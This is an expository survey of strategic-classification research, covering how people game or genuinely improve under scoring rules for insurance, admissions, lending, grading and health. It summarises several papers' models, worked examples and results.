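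Shavit and colleagues consider three goals: making customers safer, predicting each customer's accident costs accurately, and estimating the true effect of each feature. In the example, these goals require different rules. Rewarding car ownership improves safety but predicts badly, because it also gives a discount to existing owners who are no safer than before. Driving a minivan helps predict accident costs, because many minivan drivers are careful parents, but nobody becomes safer by buying one. The licence is the only visible feature with a true effect of its own, and rewarding it increases accidents. If the insurer could see every feature that affects accidents, including defensive driving, the true effects would be the best weights for all three goals.

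Prediction is the hardest of the three to optimise. Shavit and colleagues split the error into two parts: the error on people before they respond, and the error in predicting how their responses change their outcomes. A feature such as minivan ownership can reduce the first part and increase the second, so the best balance depends on how many people respond. Their method is efficient if the rule that ignores responses overestimates how much those responses improve outcomes. The decision-maker can then lower the weights that are too high, whereas after an underestimate it would have to raise weights by an unknown amount.

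The guarantees depend on a simple model in which effects are linear, the cost of effort rises with its square, everyone who responds takes the same action, and new people arrive in every round. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that decisions become much less accurate while the decision-maker is experimenting, and that each round lasts until the outcomes are known. They think the approach suits short-term creditworthiness better than long-term professional success.

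Some of the burden of experimenting falls on the people in the experiment. When the insurer tests the motorcycle licence, customers become more dangerous drivers in response, which puts them and other road users at risk. If the insurer runs its tests side by side, two identical drivers pay different premiums because they were put in different groups.

### Learning from ordinary retraining

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, doubt that many institutions would experiment like this. A bank may not want to ignore most of what it knows about its customers just to learn which features matter. But banks update their rules from time to time, and Bechavod and colleagues show that under some conditions these updates are enough to find the causal features.

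In one hypothetical example, a university's records show that an applicant's school grades and the make of car in which the family arrives on visit day both predict success. If the university gives weight to the car, families rent expensive ones. The next batch of records then contains many applicants with expensive cars and ordinary results, so the correlation weakens and the university reduces the weight when it refits the rule. If it gives weight to grades, applicants study harder and do better at university, so it keeps the weight on grades.

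Before anyone responds to the admissions rule, the university might be unable to separate the effects of the two features. If they always had the same value, a rule with a weight of 1 on grades would fit the records as well as one with 0.3 on grades and 0.7 on cars. Under the second rule, a family that raised its car score by one unit would raise the applicant's predicted success by 0.7 without changing the actual chance of success. The university can therefore discover the mistake when families game the rule, as long as it waits to see how these students perform.

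The university learns only about features that people change. Suppose each unit of a first feature adds 1 to the outcome, each unit of a second adds 2, and both take the same effort to change. If the university begins with more weight on the first feature, everyone works on that one. The university learns that it is worth 1, but has no evidence about the second. When many sets of weights fit the data equally well, standard software often returns the smallest weights, which here gives the second feature a weight of zero. Everyone keeps working on the first feature, and the university never discovers that the second is worth twice as much.

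Bechavod and colleagues solve this with a different tie-breaking rule, which puts a large weight on a feature that nobody has yet changed. They prove that people eventually invest in every feature and that the university's weights approach the true ones. But the rule brings back some of the deliberate experimentation that they expected a bank to avoid. For a while, the decision-maker rewards a feature heavily without knowing whether it matters, and the people who respond may be wasting their money.

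Their proof also requires that people make real changes. A student who cheats in an exam gets a higher mark without learning anything, so the university may conclude that marks don't matter, even though studying for the exam would have helped. In their basic model, each person spends their whole budget on changing one feature, and this doesn't affect the others. If people always changed two features together, nobody could tell which one affected the outcome. The proof also assumes that nothing outside the records influences both the features and the outcome. This is unlikely to hold for school-leavers, because family background affects both their grades and their later success.

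### When background affects both scores and success

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with a method from economics. An *instrument* is something that changes the suspected cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and is unrelated to the hidden background. Harris and colleagues point out that the published rule can serve as an instrument.

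Suppose the university varies the weights in its admissions formula from term to term, without regard to who is applying. When it gives test scores more weight, applicants' average score rises by 40 points, but their later college grades stay the same. When it gives school grades more weight, school grades rise by 0.2 and college grades by 0.1. Applicants in different terms have similar backgrounds on average, so background cannot explain these differences. The university can conclude that raising test scores doesn't improve college grades, and that raising school grades by one point raises college grades by 0.5. With several features, the method first estimates how the weights change the features and the outcome, then combines the two estimates to get the effect of each feature.

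Harris and colleagues tested the instrument method on data modelled on the records of 1,000 students. They set the true effect of the SAT, an American admissions test, on college grades to zero and that of school grades to 0.5. They also gave disadvantaged students lower starting scores and lower college grades, and made it harder for them to improve. Ordinary regression estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 points, however many applicants it included. The instrument method's estimate moved steadily towards the correct answer of zero as applicants were added. Since the researchers built the data to fit their assumptions, the test shows that the method can remove this bias but not how large the bias is in real admissions.

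The method fails if the university chooses its weights with particular applicants in mind, for example by changing the formula in years when it expects a weaker intake. It also fails for the car insurer, as Harris and colleagues note about the model of Shavit and colleagues, because the rule changes how defensively people drive, which affects accidents without passing through any feature the insurer can see. Harris and colleagues assume that the hidden background is fixed, which is more plausible for a student's family circumstances than for a driver's habits.

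A university that has always used one formula would need to vary it on purpose, and Harris and colleagues concede that random rules "may be seen as unfair in some settings." They suggest keeping the variation within whatever limits the setting allows. Less variation makes the experiment longer. Under their guarantee, halving the variance of the weights means the university needs four times as many applicants for the same precision.

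They also argue that using the true effects is fairer. Suppose two applicants have the same school grades and the same ability to improve them, but only one can afford test coaching. If test scores have no effect on college success, any weight on them favours the coached applicant, and the gap between the two predictions can grow without limit as the university adds more features of this kind. With the true effects as weights, applicants get similar predictions if they have similar causal features and can improve them with similar ease. The rule that improves outcomes most can differ from this one, because it also accounts for how readily effort changes each feature.

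Shavit, Bechavod, Harris and their colleagues all assume that the decision-maker sees the outcome for everyone it scores. A car insurer can come fairly close to this with its own customers. But a university doesn't see the college grades of applicants it rejects, and a lender doesn't learn whether people would have repaid loans they never got. The three methods also predict a number with a linear formula and rely on people knowing the rule and responding to it rationally. Harris and colleagues say researchers should check these assumptions about behaviour in each setting before trusting the estimates.

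### Accuracy when labels can change

A lender with a cut-off gives a yes or a no. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) study this kind of decision in *Causal Strategic Classification*. They ask how to keep the classifier accurate when people's responses to it may change their labels, whether or not the decision-maker wants to encourage improvement. They separate features that affect the label from those that only correlate with it, and allow for other causes of the label that the decision-maker cannot see.

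Suppose an applicant moves from a score of 520, where 60% of past borrowers repaid, to 600, where 80% did. If the score depends only on features that don't affect repayment, the applicant's chance of repaying stays at 60%. People who move to 600 are then less likely to repay than those who were already there, so the old link between score and repayment no longer holds. If the lender knows how people respond to a rule, it can still work out the best one from its old records, because it can calculate who will end up at 600.

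If the score depends only on causal features, and these are unrelated to the unseen causes, the applicant's chance rises to 80%. Shrivastava and colleagues' optimistic assumption about new arrivals is correct under this condition, but the condition may fail even for paying off debt. If people with little debt also tend to have secure jobs, some of the 80% is due to the jobs, and an applicant who pays off a debt without getting a more secure job probably ends up between 60% and 80%. Scoring on causal features may also lead people to combinations of features that were rare in the old records, where the lender has little evidence about repayment.

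Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method uses both kinds of feature. It estimates how labels will change, retrains on the responses to earlier rules and, in one version, deliberately encourages people to move to combinations about which little is known. They tested it on a public dataset about card fraud, with these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Net share of labels improved | Average user welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
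| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 0.3% | 0.25 |
| Guards against gaming, treats labels as fixed | 78.4% | 0.8% | −0.16 |
| Allows for changing labels | 86.6% | 10.2% | −0.48 |
| Same, with deliberate exploration | 87.8% | 12.2% | −0.65 |

Welfare is the value of the decisions to users minus the burden of responding to them, on a scale from −1 to 1. The most accurate method also produced the most improvement, but it had the lowest welfare because it led users to make burdensome changes. Exploration added 1.2 percentage points of accuracy and lowered welfare by another 0.17.

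In a second test, on spam data, the researchers included a feature that helps up to a point and then does harm. The method that treats labels as fixed pushed people past that point and turned 7.2% of all cases from positive to negative. Its accuracy appeared to be 91.2% when measured against the old labels, but was actually 84.0%. The method that allows for changing labels avoided pushing people too far and reached 92.4%.

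Both datasets are real, but the responses and the changed labels come from a model, because records don't show what would have happened to the same people with different features. The method also needs someone to say in advance which features are causal, which Miller and colleagues proved is hard to learn. But when Horowitz and Rosenfeld assigned features to the wrong category, accuracy fell slowly, and on the fraud data it dropped to the level of the method with fixed labels only when every feature was wrong. Leaving out the same features reduced accuracy more, so a decision-maker who is unsure of a feature's category may do better to guess it than to drop the feature.

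### Who decides what counts as gaming?

With enough evidence, we can use the causal definition to determine whether an extra credit card makes someone more likely to repay. But the definition depends on a label the decision-maker chose, and it can give odd results for people who were already qualified. In the earlier example of the employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications, a careful applicant who is not a native speaker pays a proofreader and gets the job. This counts as gaming because the proofreader hasn't made the applicant any better at the work, even though it keeps the employer from turning away a good candidate. Similarly, when a lender raises its cut-off from 600 to 700 to guard against gaming, a qualified borrower with a score of 650 has to game the score to get a loan.

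A response can improve the label and still not be the one the decision-maker prefers. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, consider a patient who can reduce the risk of heart disease by taking cholesterol-lowering drugs or by eating better. Both reduce the risk, so neither is gaming, but a doctor may prefer the change of diet. Their model lets the decision-maker specify which kinds of effort are desirable, though a patient who has tried several diets without success might disagree with the doctor's preference.

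In 2019 the sociologist Malte Ziewitz published a study of British consultants who help websites rank higher in search results. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises it as a study of the "ethical work" these consultants do. Almost everything they do is meant to influence a ranking, and the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable methods keeps shifting. The causal definition would help only if everyone agreed on what the ranking ought to measure.

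In *When Users Control the Algorithms*, Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) studied users' perspectives through tweets about the "Twitter algorithm". They argue that fairness research has concentrated on how algorithms distribute benefits and should pay more attention to the experience of the people being classified. On Miller and colleagues' reading, users' legitimate claim to control doesn't depend on whether the label improves.

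Some people change their behaviour to protest against a system, not to get a favourable decision, as Bambauer and Zarsky point out in *The Algorithm Game* (2018). Models that assume every agent wants a favourable decision leave this motive out. Bambauer and Zarsky also find that the law encourages some responses to a system and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. A decision-maker that tries to eliminate every unhelpful response puts accuracy first, but the people it classifies may care more about fairness, efficiency and autonomy.

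Companies and governments often cite the risk of gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, an article in a Canadian law journal, argues that people can game such rules in only a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about how the rules work. Whether they can depends partly on how closely the features a rule uses track what the decision-maker cares about, and on how easily people can change those features. An institution that wants to keep its rule secret for this reason would therefore need evidence about its own features, but the people it judges can't easily check that evidence while the rule is secret.

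## Which kinds of effort can a scoring rule encourage?

A decision-maker who sees only the results of people's effort may be unable to encourage the kind of effort it wants. For example, a teacher wants students to study but sees only their marks, which cheating may raise faster than studying does. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when such a decision-maker can still find a rule that makes the wanted effort the best response.

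In their model, an agent has a fixed budget of effort $B$, such as the free hours in a week, and divides it among several actions. The division $x=(x_1,\dots,x_m)$ is the agent's *effort profile*. One action can raise several features, and several actions can raise the same feature. If each unit of effort on action $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ji}$ to feature $i$, the value of that feature is

$$F_i=f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}x_j\Big),$$

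where $f_i$ is an increasing function that may flatten out, so that the tenth hour adds less than the first. The decision-maker sees the features but not the effort, and computes a score from the features alone. The agent wants the highest possible score and cares about nothing else. The decision-maker says which actions are desirable, so the model doesn't need the causal definition of improvement.

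Kleinberg and Raghavan consider all *monotone* rules, under which raising features never lowers the score and there is always at least one feature whose increase raises it. Agents therefore always spend their whole effort budget, and the rule affects only where the effort goes.

### A teacher who sees only marks

Suppose a class has a test and some homework, and a unit of a student's effort adds these points:

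| Action | Test | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |
| Studying | 2 | 2 |

A unit of studying raises a student's test and homework marks by 2 points each, while a unit of cheating raises only the test mark, by 3 points, and a unit of copying raises only the homework mark, also by 3. If only the test counted, students would cheat, and if only homework counted, they would copy. But if each counts for half the grade, a unit of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5. More generally, if the test has weight $w$ and homework has weight $1-w$, studying always adds 2, cheating adds $3w$ and copying adds $3(1-w)$, so studying is best when $w$ is between one third and two thirds.

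The teacher succeeds because studying improves both marks at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a review site could use the same idea. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors. A ranking that balances reviews and visits therefore gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food.

If cheating and copying each add 5 points, no weighting of the two marks prevents both. The test can count for at most 40% of the grade if it is to keep students from cheating, but it must count for at least 60% to keep them from copying. A more complex formula wouldn't solve the problem either. Instead of studying for an hour, a student can cheat for 24 minutes and copy for 24, which gives the same two marks and leaves 12 minutes to raise them further. Any monotone rule gives that student at least as good a grade as one who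 studied for the full hour.

### When other actions can replace the wanted one

The 48 minutes in this example are 0.8 of an hour, or 2/5 + 2/5. Kleinberg and Raghavan generalise this calculation. They define the *substitutability* of an action $j$ as the least total effort that does at least as much for every feature as one unit of $j$:

$$\kappa_j=\min_{y\ge 0}\;\sum_k y_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k\alpha_{ki}\,y_k\ge\alpha_{ji}\ \text{ for every feature } i.$$

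Here $y_k$ is the effort that the substitute puts into action $k$. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. $\kappa$ is never more than 1, because one unit of $j$ can always replace itself. When cheating and copying add 3 points each, the dishonest substitute for a unit of studying takes 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33 units, so $\kappa$ for studying is 1. When they add 5 points each, $\kappa$ is 0.8.

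If $\kappa_j$ is less than 1, no monotone rule can get an agent to put any effort into action $j$. The proof uses the same argument as the 48-minute example. However much effort the agent puts into $j$, the substitute produces features that are at least as good with less effort, and the agent can use the remaining effort to raise the score.

If $\kappa_j$ equals 1, a linear rule, which adds up the features with fixed weights, can get the agent to spend the whole budget on $j$. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this using the fact that every linear programme has a dual with the same optimal value. The dual problem here is to find feature weights that maximise what a unit of $j$ earns, provided no action earns more than 1. If $\kappa_j$ is 1, some weights make $j$ earn 1 and no other action earn more, and these weights give the decision-maker the desired rule. In the first classroom, weights of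 1/4 on each mark work because studying then earns 1 and cheating earns 0.75. In the second, neither weight can exceed 1/5, so studying earns at most 0.8.

If returns diminish, the decision-maker divides each weight by the slope of $f_i$ at the target profile. The budget and the shape of the returns therefore affect which weights encourage that profile, but not whether such weights exist.

A profile may also combine several actions. An agent might then be able to replace the combination with something that takes less effort, even if no single action in it can be replaced that way, so the programme has to check every mixture of the actions involved. The main theorem shows that, in all these cases, if any monotone rule can induce a profile, a linear rule can too. Linear rules can then also induce every other profile that uses only those actions, in any proportions. A fast algorithm either finds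 the weights or shows that none exist.

To "induce" a profile means only to make it one of the agent's best responses. If returns are constant, a student will split their time between studying alone and studying in a group only if both earn the same, and they would lose nothing by spending all of it on either one. The teacher's rule from the theorem therefore allows the split but doesn't make students prefer it.

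### Encouraging several things at once

Balanced weights can also be the wrong choice. Suppose a school wants pupils to study mathematics and history. Each unit of study adds 3 points to the mark in that subject, and each unit of practice in test-taking tricks adds 2 points to both marks. If only one subject counts, pupils study that subject, because study adds 3 points to their score and the tricks add 2. If the school averages these two rules, so that each subject counts for half, studying either subject adds only 1.5 points and the tricks still add 2, so pupils practise the tricks instead.

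With many subjects, some pairs may share a trick like this. To get pupils to study as many subjects as possible, the school has to find the largest set in which no two subjects share a trick. This is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard. Kleinberg and Raghavan use this construction to prove that finding the best profile a rule can induce is NP-hard in general, even for some simple measures of what is best. The problem is easy if the decision-maker approves of only a few actions, or if it can induce all the actions it approves of at the same time.

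Fitting a rule to past records raises the same difficulty. A college might want the weights that best predict later success among those that encourage the right effort. It can find them efficiently if it wants to encourage a single action, but the problem can be NP-hard if it accepts several.

### Grades compared with wages

Economists had studied how rewards move effort between tasks long before this. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom consider an employee who divides effort $t$ among several tasks, some of which are harder to measure than others. The employer sees noisy measures of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a rate $a_i$ for each measure. The best rates maximise

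$$B(t)-C(t)-\tfrac12\,r\,a^{\top}\Sigma\,a,$$

given the effort that the employee will choose in response to them. Here $B$ is the benefit to the employer and $C$ the burden of the work on the employee. The last term is the cost of making the employee's pay depend on luck, which grows with the employee's dislike of risk, $r$, and with the noise in the measures, $\Sigma$.

When tasks compete for the same attention, paying more for one draws effort away from the others. Holmström and Milgrom show that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage. This result supports critics of paying teachers by test scores. Holmström and Milgrom think it may also explain why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage.

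Unlike an employer paying wages, a teacher gives up nothing by awarding a high grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also leaves out luck and risk aversion, so the only question is whether any rule can produce the desired effort, not whether the incentive is worth providing. Giving everyone the same grade would be the equivalent of a fixed wage. Monotone rules exclude this, and it would give a student who cares only about grades no reason to make any effort.

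Kleinberg and Raghavan say their model differs from the older ones mainly in the behaviour it allows. The older models typically aim to encourage one action, and chance affects the one outcome that is observed. In the classroom, different mixtures of actions can lead to the same set of marks, and chance plays no part. Holmström and Milgrom start from a model in which pay is linear, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a linear rule is enough. The economists Hermalin and Katz used duality in a similar way in 1991. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020) show in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* that under a linear rule, a single agent faces the same problem in the basic version of both models, so some classic results about contracts also apply to grading.

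Holmström and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task by restricting whatever competes with it. This can work in the classroom where cheating and copying each add 5 points. Suppose the teacher supervises the test, which reduces the return on cheating to 3. Earning the same points as a unit of studying then takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/5 of a unit of copying, or about 1.07 units in total. Students will therefore study if the test counts for between 60% and 67% of the grade, even if the teacher leaves homework unsupervised.

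### If the teacher gets the numbers wrong

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the decision-maker knows how much every action adds to every feature. A teacher is unlikely to know this about cheating, and the range of weights that encourage studying can be narrow. If cheating and copying each add 3.5 points instead of 3, the test must count for between 43% and 57% of the grade. If they each add 4, only an even split works, and studying then only ties with cheating.

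Equal weights are the safest choice only if the two kinds of dishonesty add the same number of points. If cheating adds 5 points to the test score and copying adds 2.5 to the homework score, students are better off studying only when the test counts for between 20% and 40% of the grade. A teacher who assumed that both added 3 and split the grade evenly would encourage cheating on the test, which would raise the grade by 2.5 points, compared with 2 for studying.

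The model also assumes that students calculate perfectly. If the test counts for 60% in the original classroom, studying earns 2 points and cheating earns 1.8, so a student who overestimates the return on cheating by an eighth will cheat. With equal weights, a student would have to overestimate it by more than a third. But a student who enjoys the subject or feels guilty about cheating may study even if the weights favour cheating.

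The theorem is also limited to scores that can always go higher, while a lender often gives only a yes or a no. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules are appropriate when results are restricted in this way.

### Learning that lasts

A student who cheats on one test has to cheat again on the next, but a student who studies may remember the material. Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021), in *Stateful Strategic Regression*, extend the model to several rounds of assessment. In their version of the classroom, cheating and copying each add 3 points and studying adds only 1 to each mark. In a single round, no rule can get students to study. But suppose there are three rounds, students keep everything they learn, and they want the highest total over all three. If the test and homework always have equal weight, a unit of effort in each round is worth this much over the rest of the course:

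| Round | Studying | Cheating or copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Students study in the first two rounds and cheat in the last. No other weights would get them to study in the last round, because either cheating or copying always earns at least 1.5 points there.

Harris, Heidari and Wu find that a long enough course can get students to study, at least in the earlier rounds, as long as they retain some of what they learn. If a tenth of each unit of learning carried over to each later round, studying would need five further rounds to catch up with cheating. Students also have to know the future weights and plan ahead, which is a lot to assume of students who are tempted to cheat.

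Linear rules are still enough here, though the weights may need to change from round to round. Harris, Heidari and Wu also give a fast algorithm for finding the best sequence of rules, but their proof that it works has a gap. The proof relies on the claim that if rules can induce two effort plans, they can also induce the average of the two. The school with mathematics and history is a counterexample, even in a single round. The school can get pupils to spend all their time on either subject but not half on each, because they could get the same marks by spending three quarters of that time on tricks.

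### One rule for different students

All the results so far assume that every student has the same abilities. Alon and colleagues study what happens when abilities differ. In their main example, one type of student can cheat only on homework and the other only on the test. A unit of cheating adds 9 points to the mark that the student can fake. A unit of studying adds $p$ points to that mark and 4 points to the other.

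With only one type in the class, the teacher could count just the mark that those students can't fake. With both types and a single rule, the answer depends on $p$:

- If $p$ is 6, equal weights work. Studying earns 5 points and cheating 4.5.
- If $p$ is 4, no linear rule works. Equal weights give 4 points for studying and 4.5 for cheating, and shifting the weights makes cheating even more attractive to one of the two types. But the teacher can base the grade on the lower of the two marks. Cheating doesn't raise a student's lower mark, so everyone studies.
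- If $p$ is 1, no monotone rule works.

The theorem that linear rules are always enough fails when students differ. Alon and colleagues construct cases with any number of types of student in which the best linear rule leads only one type to make the right effort, while a more complicated rule leads every type to do so.

In the impossible case, a student who can cheat on homework but spends all their effort studying gets 4 on the test and 1 on homework. An honest student of the other type gets 1 and 4. If the first student spends half their effort cheating, they get 2 and 5, which beats the second student's marks on both. So the first student will cheat unless their honest work earns a higher grade than the second student's. But the second student can beat the first one's honest marks in the same way, so they would also need the higher grade, and both can't have it.

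Alon and colleagues say that one agent can *imitate* another if the first can use unapproved effort to match or beat the features that the second gets honestly. They prove that a monotone rule can get everyone to make approved effort if and only if the decision-maker can assign approved profiles so that no cycle of imitation includes an agent who can strictly beat the honest features of the agent they imitate. Under such a rule, a student who could beat another student's honest marks by cheating must get a higher grade than that student. The higher grade is in effect a reward for not cheating, and it goes to the students with the best opportunities to cheat.

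If the decision-maker wants everyone to follow one particular profile, it can quickly find a suitable rule or show that none exists. If no rule can persuade everyone, persuading as many people as possible is NP-complete for monotone rules, even with only two features. For linear rules, the problem can be solved efficiently when the number of features is fixed. A teacher may therefore have to choose between a simple rule that is easy to optimise and a complicated one that could persuade more students but is hard to find. Using a separate rule for each type would avoid the problem, but Alon and colleagues assume that fairness requires the same rule for everyone.

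### Encouraging a better diet by measuring blood pressure

In the classroom example, effort leads directly to marks. Efthymiou and colleagues also let features affect one another, so a patient who eats better may lower their blood pressure too. The agents in their model fall short of a cut-off by a known amount and try to reach it with the least effort.

Let $v_f$ be the amount by which a unit of effort on feature $f$ raises the score. It includes the weight that the rule gives to $f$ and the effects of $f$ on other features that the rule uses, along every causal path. If $e_f$ is the effort on feature $f$ and $c_f$ reflects how burdensome it is, the total cost is

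$$\Big(\sum_f c_f\,|e_f|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

When $p=1$, the costs add up and the agent, like the lender's applicants, only needs to work on the feature with the highest $v_f/c_f$. When $p$ is greater than 1, spreading effort lowers the total cost, so the agent puts some into every feature that helps, in proportion to $(v_f/c_f)^{1/(p-1)}$.

Efthymiou and colleagues apply this to the risk of cardiovascular disease. A doctor wants patients to drink less, eat better, exercise and stop smoking, but can't observe these habits reliably. The doctor can measure diabetes, blood fats, blood pressure and obesity, which patients can also treat directly. With the causal links that the researchers used, a unit of effort raises the score by these amounts under two possible rules:

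| Effort on | Rule that uses only blood pressure | Rule that weights all four conditions equally |
|---|---|---|
| Diet | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Physical activity | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Smoking | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Alcohol | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Treating blood pressure directly | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Suppose every kind of effort is equally burdensome. If $p=1$ and the rule uses only blood pressure, patients treat their blood pressure directly and change nothing else. If $p=1$ and the rule uses all four conditions, they change their diet, because diet improves all four. If $p=2$, patients put about three quarters of their effort into lifestyle even when the rule uses only blood pressure. A rule can therefore encourage effort that the decision-maker never sees, but how well it does so depends on how the burdens of different efforts combine, which the decision-maker may not know.

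In simulations by Efthymiou and colleagues, which use $p=2$, patients put most of their effort into lifestyle unless they were very unsure of the rule. But the researchers took the causal links from a survey in which experts rated how far they agreed that one factor causes another, and turned the strength of that agreement into the size of the effect. Experts can be certain that a cause is real and still think its effect is small. It is also doubtful that the changes are equally hard to make, since taking a pill is much easier for most people than giving up smoking. If direct treatment were easy enough, patients would choose it under either rule when $p=1$.

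Finding a good rule is again harder when the decision-maker wants to encourage effort on more than one feature. If only one feature is desirable and $p$ is between 1 and 3, the suitable rules form a convex set, meaning that any average of two suitable rules is also suitable. The decision-maker can then use standard methods to find the most accurate of them. With two or more desirable features, the set is not convex. Efthymiou and colleagues note that optimizing over a non-convex set is typically NP-hard, but they don't prove that this problem is. They propose instead to limit how much the undesirable features can contribute to the score. This restrains effort on those features but doesn't guarantee that any particular share of effort goes to the desirable ones.

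## Which rule works best for a whole population that can improve?

In both Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom model and Alon and colleagues' model of students with different abilities, every student starts from nothing. Real applicants start in different places. This matters a lot when there is a pass mark, because someone just below it has a reason to make an effort and someone far below does not. Moving the mark, or changing what counts towards it, therefore changes who tries to improve as well as how.

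### Raising average quality

Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, look for the rule that makes a population as good as possible after everyone has responded. If $q(x)$ is the true quality of a person with features $x$, and $\delta_g(x)$ is what that person changes their features to under a rule $g$, the aim is to maximise

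$$\mathbb{E}\left[q(\delta_g(x))\right].$$

Quality is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights are known, but the decision-maker sees only some of the features. The effort a change takes is proportional to the straight-line distance moved, at the same rate for everyone. Improving several features together therefore takes less effort than improving them one at a time, as when a student reads novels instead of memorising lists of words.

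If people benefit from every point added to their score, the best linear rule is the *projection* of true quality onto the visible features. In simple cases, this means giving each visible feature its true weight and ignoring the hidden ones. People move in the direction that the weights point, so quality rises fastest when that direction is as close as possible to the true one. The decision-maker doesn't need data on where people start. But the theorem identifies only the best direction and doesn't predict how far people will move. Rewards and costs both rise in a straight line, so people in this model either stay put or keep going without limit.

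Projection can fail badly with a pass mark, as in this example adapted from Haghtalab and colleagues. A student's quality is the sum of persistence, writing and maths, but the school sees only writing and maths. Every student starts at 0 in writing, and maths scores are spread evenly from −10 to 10. Students will move a distance of at most 1 to pass.

Projection gives writing and maths equal weight. Because maths scores vary so much, only about 7% of students are within reach of any given pass mark on this scale, and average quality rises by at most 0.05. If the school instead ignores maths, even though it matters as much as writing, and passes everyone with at least 1 in writing, every student improves their writing by 1. Average quality then also rises by 1, at least 20 times the gain under projection.

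The improvement from a pass mark is the product of two things:

$$\text{gain}(g)=(w_g\cdot w_q)\times\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance to the pass mark, if within reach}\right].$$

Here $w_g$ and $w_q$ are the weights in the rule and in true quality, both scaled to length 1. The expectation counts people who already pass, or who can't reach the pass mark, as zero. A good rule therefore has weights roughly aligned with those of true quality, and a pass mark that many people don't yet meet but can reach by changing a lot.

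Finding a crowded band of people is computationally hard when there are many features. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the decision-maker has a tool for it, since such tools often work well in practice, and that the data contain some random noise. Their algorithm tries a range of directions, finds the most crowded band for each, and considers two pass marks, one at the top of the band and one half a band higher. If at least half the people in the band are in its lower half, the first mark makes those in the lower half travel at least half the maximum distance. Otherwise, the second mark does the same for those in the upper half. Either way, the school gets at least a quarter of the best possible gain, apart from a small error.

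Haghtalab and colleagues call average quality "welfare", but it leaves out the effort people put in. In the writing example, each student's effort exactly offsets the benefit of passing, so none of them ends up better off unless better writing is valuable to them in itself. Everyone also passes, so the school can't use the result to choose between them. Haghtalab and colleagues mention the quality of accepted people as another possible goal, but leave it for future work.

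### More good loans without any bad ones

A lender cares about mistakes as well as improvement. In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) look for rules that accept as many qualified people as possible, including those who become qualified in response to the rule, while accepting few or no unqualified ones.

In their more general model, the lender has a list of possible criteria and accepts anyone who meets at least one of those it publishes. Each applicant chooses the cheapest published criterion they can afford, and meeting it may or may not make them able to repay. Take three applicants who would not repay as they are, and three criteria:

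| | Hold more credit cards | Pay off debt | Take a money course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.2, gaming | 0.6, improvement | Out of reach |
| Applicant B | Out of reach | Out of reach | 0.3, improvement |
| Applicant C | Out of reach | 0.4, improvement | 0.5, gaming |

If the lender publishes all three criteria, A opens credit cards and the lender makes a bad loan. The algorithm of Ahmadi and colleagues deletes any criterion that someone games, then checks again. Once the credit card criterion is gone, A pays off debt instead, and all three applicants become good borrowers. But if the lender made the rule even stricter by also dropping the debt criterion, C would sit through the course without learning anything, and the lender would again make a bad loan.

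Deleting a gamed criterion is never a mistake, because it was someone's easiest option on the current list and would still be their easiest on any shorter version that kept it. The algorithm therefore ends with the largest list that produces no bad loans. Anyone, in any group, who could become a good borrower under some list without bad loans does so under this one, with the least effort that any such list allows.

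The problem becomes NP-hard if the lender accepts a few bad loans in exchange for more good ones. Suppose each criterion lets in a different unqualified applicant, along with a set of qualified applicants that overlaps with the sets other criteria let in. A lender willing to make ten bad loans has to find the ten criteria that together let in the most qualified applicants. The problem is also NP-hard with no bad loans allowed if the lender can invent any criteria instead of choosing from a list.

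The list method can also work when the lender doesn't know how hard it is for people to change. The lender publishes every criterion and drops one whenever someone who met it fails to repay. This requires repayment records only for people who got loans, which a lender has. The number of applicants needed grows slightly faster than the number of criteria.

Ahmadi and colleagues also study scores that add up features, some of which people can change only by gaming. If the easiest way to raise the true score is to improve, the lender should use the true rule. If the easiest way is to game, the lender can raise the cut-off as before. This classifies everyone correctly by their original label, but nobody improves.

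The lender may do better by changing the weights. Suppose people repay if their debt points and original card points add up to at least 600. A debt point costs 0.02 and a card point 0.01, so under the true rule people open cards. If the lender halves the weight on card points, both routes cost the same per point of score, and by assumption people then choose to improve. But the lender now makes other mistakes. With a cut-off of 500 on the new score, someone with 100 card points gets a loan by reaching 450 debt points, although the true total is only 550. Someone with 400 card points and 200 debt points would repay, but can't reach the cut-off. For one feature that people can improve and one that they can game, Ahmadi and colleagues show how to find the linear rule that maximizes the number of good loans minus the number of bad ones.

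Where people start can also affect whether they game or improve. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model people who can game, improve or do neither. When improving takes moderate effort, it is still too much for people far from the cut-off. Some people who would be sure of getting in if they improved still choose gaming, which might fail, because it takes less effort.

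### A cut-off can be wrong and still make no mistakes

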